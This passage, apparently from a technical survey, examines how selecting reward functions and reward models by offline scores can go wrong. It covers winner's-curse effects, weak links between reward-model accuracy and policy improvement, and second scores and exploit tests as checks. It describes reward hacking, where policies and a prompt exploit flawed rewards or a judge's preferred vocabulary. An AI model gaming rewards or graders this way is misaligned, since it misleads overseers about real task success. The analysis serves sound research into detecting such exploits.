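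Reward hacking usually means that, during training, the policy finds behaviour that earns reward without achieving the designer's goal. This can happen even with only one candidate reward function. Reward hacking affects selection when the scoring data does not contain the exploit. An easily exploited reward function can then get a high offline score, so its systematic error is positive and the designer is more likely to choose it. Some researchers use the term more broadly, as Sun and colleagues did for PROF's decline with more rounds.

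In the table above, the winner's true value rises as the pool grows, but rare, large errors can make it fall. Suppose 1% of candidates have a flaw that gives them scores of about 0.95, although their true value is 0.50. A pool of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one such candidate, and a pool of 100 has a 63% chance. The winner's expected true value falls from 0.631 with 16 candidates to 0.565 with 100 and 0.50 with 1,000. Testing the flawed candidates on fresh pairs would give the same high scores each time.

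Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found this kind of decline when choosing among answers written by a language model. They used a reward model, a neural network trained to score such answers, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers to each question. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring the answers again would not have prevented the decline.

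### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Most tests of how well an offline score predicts the trained policy's performance have used reward models for language models. The score is usually accuracy on pairs of answers, as in the running example.

An accurate reward model can be slow to train on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the outputs the current policy is likely to produce. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely, and the size of the change depends on the gaps between rewards, so the policy changes slowly when all the likely outputs get nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3.

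Accuracy depends only on how a reward function orders behaviours, so it does not measure the size of the gaps between their rewards. Suppose a robot can fall, stand, shuffle, walk or run. One reward function gives these behaviours 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and another gives them 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 4. Both order the behaviours perfectly, but the second gives almost no guidance to a robot that has not yet learned to run.

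Razin and colleagues built a reward model with perfect accuracy but small gaps between its scores. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the training data, the policy's improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, one of them built to make this point, so it isn't a general rule. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, where an inaccurate reward model can eventually make the policy worse.

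In a broader test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) trained each of four language models with 13 existing reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 in every case and sometimes negative. This is a serious problem for selection, because the reward models had widely varying benchmark scores. Both studies measured improvement with another reward model instead of human judgement, so that measure was imperfect too.

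The systematic error in the running example is mild by comparison. Its standard deviation is 0.04, so accuracy on unlimited pairs has a correlation of 0.78 with true value. A correlation of 0.4 would require a standard deviation of about 0.115. The winner's true value would then average only 0.633, and even a perfect re-estimate would overstate it by 0.17.

Some ranking errors matter much more than others. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs if it produces them much more often than the best ones. Mistakenly giving the mediocre outputs too low a reward can speed up learning. The researchers therefore tried an adjusted accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse outputs' rewards are below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were below 0.4.

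They also trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes taught the model only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. A designer could not choose between the rewards by looking only at how each ranks finished answers.

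Two reports suggest that a reward model's benchmark score is an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy it trains. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other's performance collapsed. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better policy, and a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Its smaller reward model tended to encourage longer answers. Better benchmarks may reduce this problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks.

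### Rewards that help at different stages of training

The value of a generated reward function can also depend on how skilled the policy already is. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a few candidates by copying a partly trained policy, training one copy briefly on each candidate, and testing the copies on the same measure of success. On a cabinet-opening task, comparisons that started from weak policies were unstable or favoured a reward that gave credit for early progress. Later comparisons favoured a reward closer to the task.

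They then compared using one reward throughout against warming up briefly on an early reward and then switching to another. The table gives the average peak success score over eight seeds.

| Family of candidates | One reward throughout | Warm-up, then switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.215 | 0.389 |
| Written by a language model, lightly curated | 0.145 | 0.207 |
| Written by a language model, minimally filtered | 0.211 | 0.639 |

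Wu and colleagues conclude that the best way to deploy generated rewards varies across families. On average, a warm-up performs best in all three, but by very different amounts. Their evidence for different rules comes mainly from a separate test, in which they chose a rule on one set of seeds and evaluated it on five other seeds. They chose the warm-up for two families and a single reward for the lightly curated one. The paper reports two different results for that single-reward rule, 0.125 and 0.298, so the evidence for any particular rule is weak.

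Comparisons made early in training are unstable, which is another reason to distrust scores from short training runs. A candidate reward may be useful for a warm-up but poor for the whole run, so the designer should decide how training will use the reward before scoring the candidates.

### A repeatable score that predicted little

A score can be repeatable but still fail to predict the outcome, as a study of image classifiers shows. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) searched for programs that transform training images, for example by cropping or recolouring them. They scored each program by training a classifier for one epoch, a single pass through the images, and then retrained the best ten from each search for 20 epochs.

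The rank correlation between the one-epoch score and the final accuracy was 0.76 on a set of house-number images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of everyday images, it was close to zero with the main type of network, ResNet. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Source of programs | Candidates | Best score after 1 epoch | Best accuracy after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 1 | 0.583 | 0.766 |
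| Brute-force search | 6,000 | 0.612 | 0.812 |
| Language model (OlympicCoder) | 10 | 0.471 | 0.873 |
| Fine-tuned language model (Qwen) | 270 | 0.597 | 0.888 |

Among the five sources that generated candidates, brute-force search had the highest mean selection score and the lowest mean final accuracy. A likely reason is that strong transformations slow early learning, so they score poorly after one epoch even when they help later.

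Noise seems to explain little of this failure. When Shrestha and colleagues scored all 6,000 brute-force programs with a second type of network, the two sets of one-epoch scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, and 0.82 among programs in the same range of scores as the retrained ones. Repeating the one-epoch test would therefore have produced much the same ranking. But the retrained programs were mostly near the top of that range, where noise may matter more.

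Shrestha and colleagues argue that the language models did better partly because their small pools gave them less chance to exploit errors in the score. They did not test this by retraining a small random sample of the brute-force programs without selecting by score. Another possible explanation is that the language models could write transformations that the brute-force search could not express. If the score were unrelated to the outcome, choosing by score from 6,000 programs would be no worse than choosing one at random. The poor result therefore suggests that the brute-force programs were worse to begin with, or that the highest-scoring ones tended to do worse than the rest.

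### A different kind of score

A designer has to use a different kind of evidence to expose systematic error. One option is to choose the winner by its accuracy on preference pairs, then score it another way, such as by task success after training in a simulator. If the second score's systematic errors average zero and are unrelated to the first's, choosing by the first score does not favour candidates that the second overrates, so the second score is right on average, even for the winner. If the two kinds of systematic error have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, about half of the 0.035 remains.

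The two scores also need a common scale. The designer can score a few randomly chosen candidates both ways to learn the usual difference, then check whether the winner's difference is unusually large. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case where a second measure exposed a false improvement. Rewriting a prompt raised a system's pass rate with a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because its explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

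Yu and colleagues used unusualness as their second score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted a penalty from the scores of answers where the prediction was poor. On school mathematics, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. The penalty cannot detect flaws common in typical answers, and it may reject an excellent answer for being unusual.

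A second score cannot reveal an error that it shares with the first. If the task description omits a safety requirement, and a language model uses that description both to label the pairs and to write the success measure, neither score will reflect the requirement.

The same limit applies to a panel of judges. In LEARN-Opt, a language model writes three analysers, each with its own performance measure and ranking rule, and the system chooses a candidate by majority vote. Cardenoso and Caarls checked how often the vote matched the choice made with a human-defined measure across 150 sets of candidates. Agreement improved with more analysers, but they found no significant gain beyond three.

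Shared errors could explain why the gains stopped. If the judges' systematic errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the variance of that error by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. The test might also have been too small to detect further gains. Using different language models and different sources of evidence would probably help more than adding judges of the same kind, but the judges could still all agree on a wrong answer.

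### Foreseen exploits and full training runs

Metoyer's reset-action test exposed a fault that no number of new seeds would have revealed. A designer who scores candidates on preference pairs can do something similar by adding pairs that contrast an exploit with the intended behaviour. For PROF's walker, this could mean perturbing the expert trajectory smoothly, so that a penalty on jitter no longer helps to distinguish the trajectory from its perturbed copies.

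The designer should report these tests separately from ordinary accuracy. If only five of 100 pairs contain exploits, failing all five lowers a candidate's accuracy by 0.05, which one standard deviation of noise could hide. The designer should reject a candidate that fails a serious exploit test, even if its accuracy is high. But these tests cover only exploits that someone has thought of, and like other held-out data, they become less informative once the language model has seen them.

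To check how well the score predicts the outcome, the designer can fully train policies on a few candidates, measure their success at the task, and fit a line that predicts success from offline score. In the running example, the true value rises by 0.38 on average for each unit of score. The calibrated forecast for the winner is therefore 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.143 = 0.654, which corrects for both noise and systematic error.

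If eight of the 16 candidates are picked at random for these runs, the slope has a standard error of about 0.2, even if the training outcomes have no noise. This makes the winner's forecast uncertain by about 0.03, nearly as much as the systematic error the slope is meant to correct. Training the four highest and four lowest scorers instead reduces the standard error to about 0.14. The low scorers should be working programs, since a few broken ones could determine the slope by themselves.

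A line fitted to eight candidates can easily miss a rare flaw, so the winner should be among those trained, with several seeds. Training must also run long enough. In the image study, accuracy after ten of the 20 epochs had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 with final accuracy, but both accuracies came from the same training runs, so early accuracy would predict final accuracy less well in a new run.

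Full training also can't reveal faults in the measure of success or differences between the simulator and the real world. For insulin dosing or sepsis treatment, the designer would have to judge the trained policies with a simulator or old patient records, and any error in the simulator or records would remain even in the calibrated forecast.
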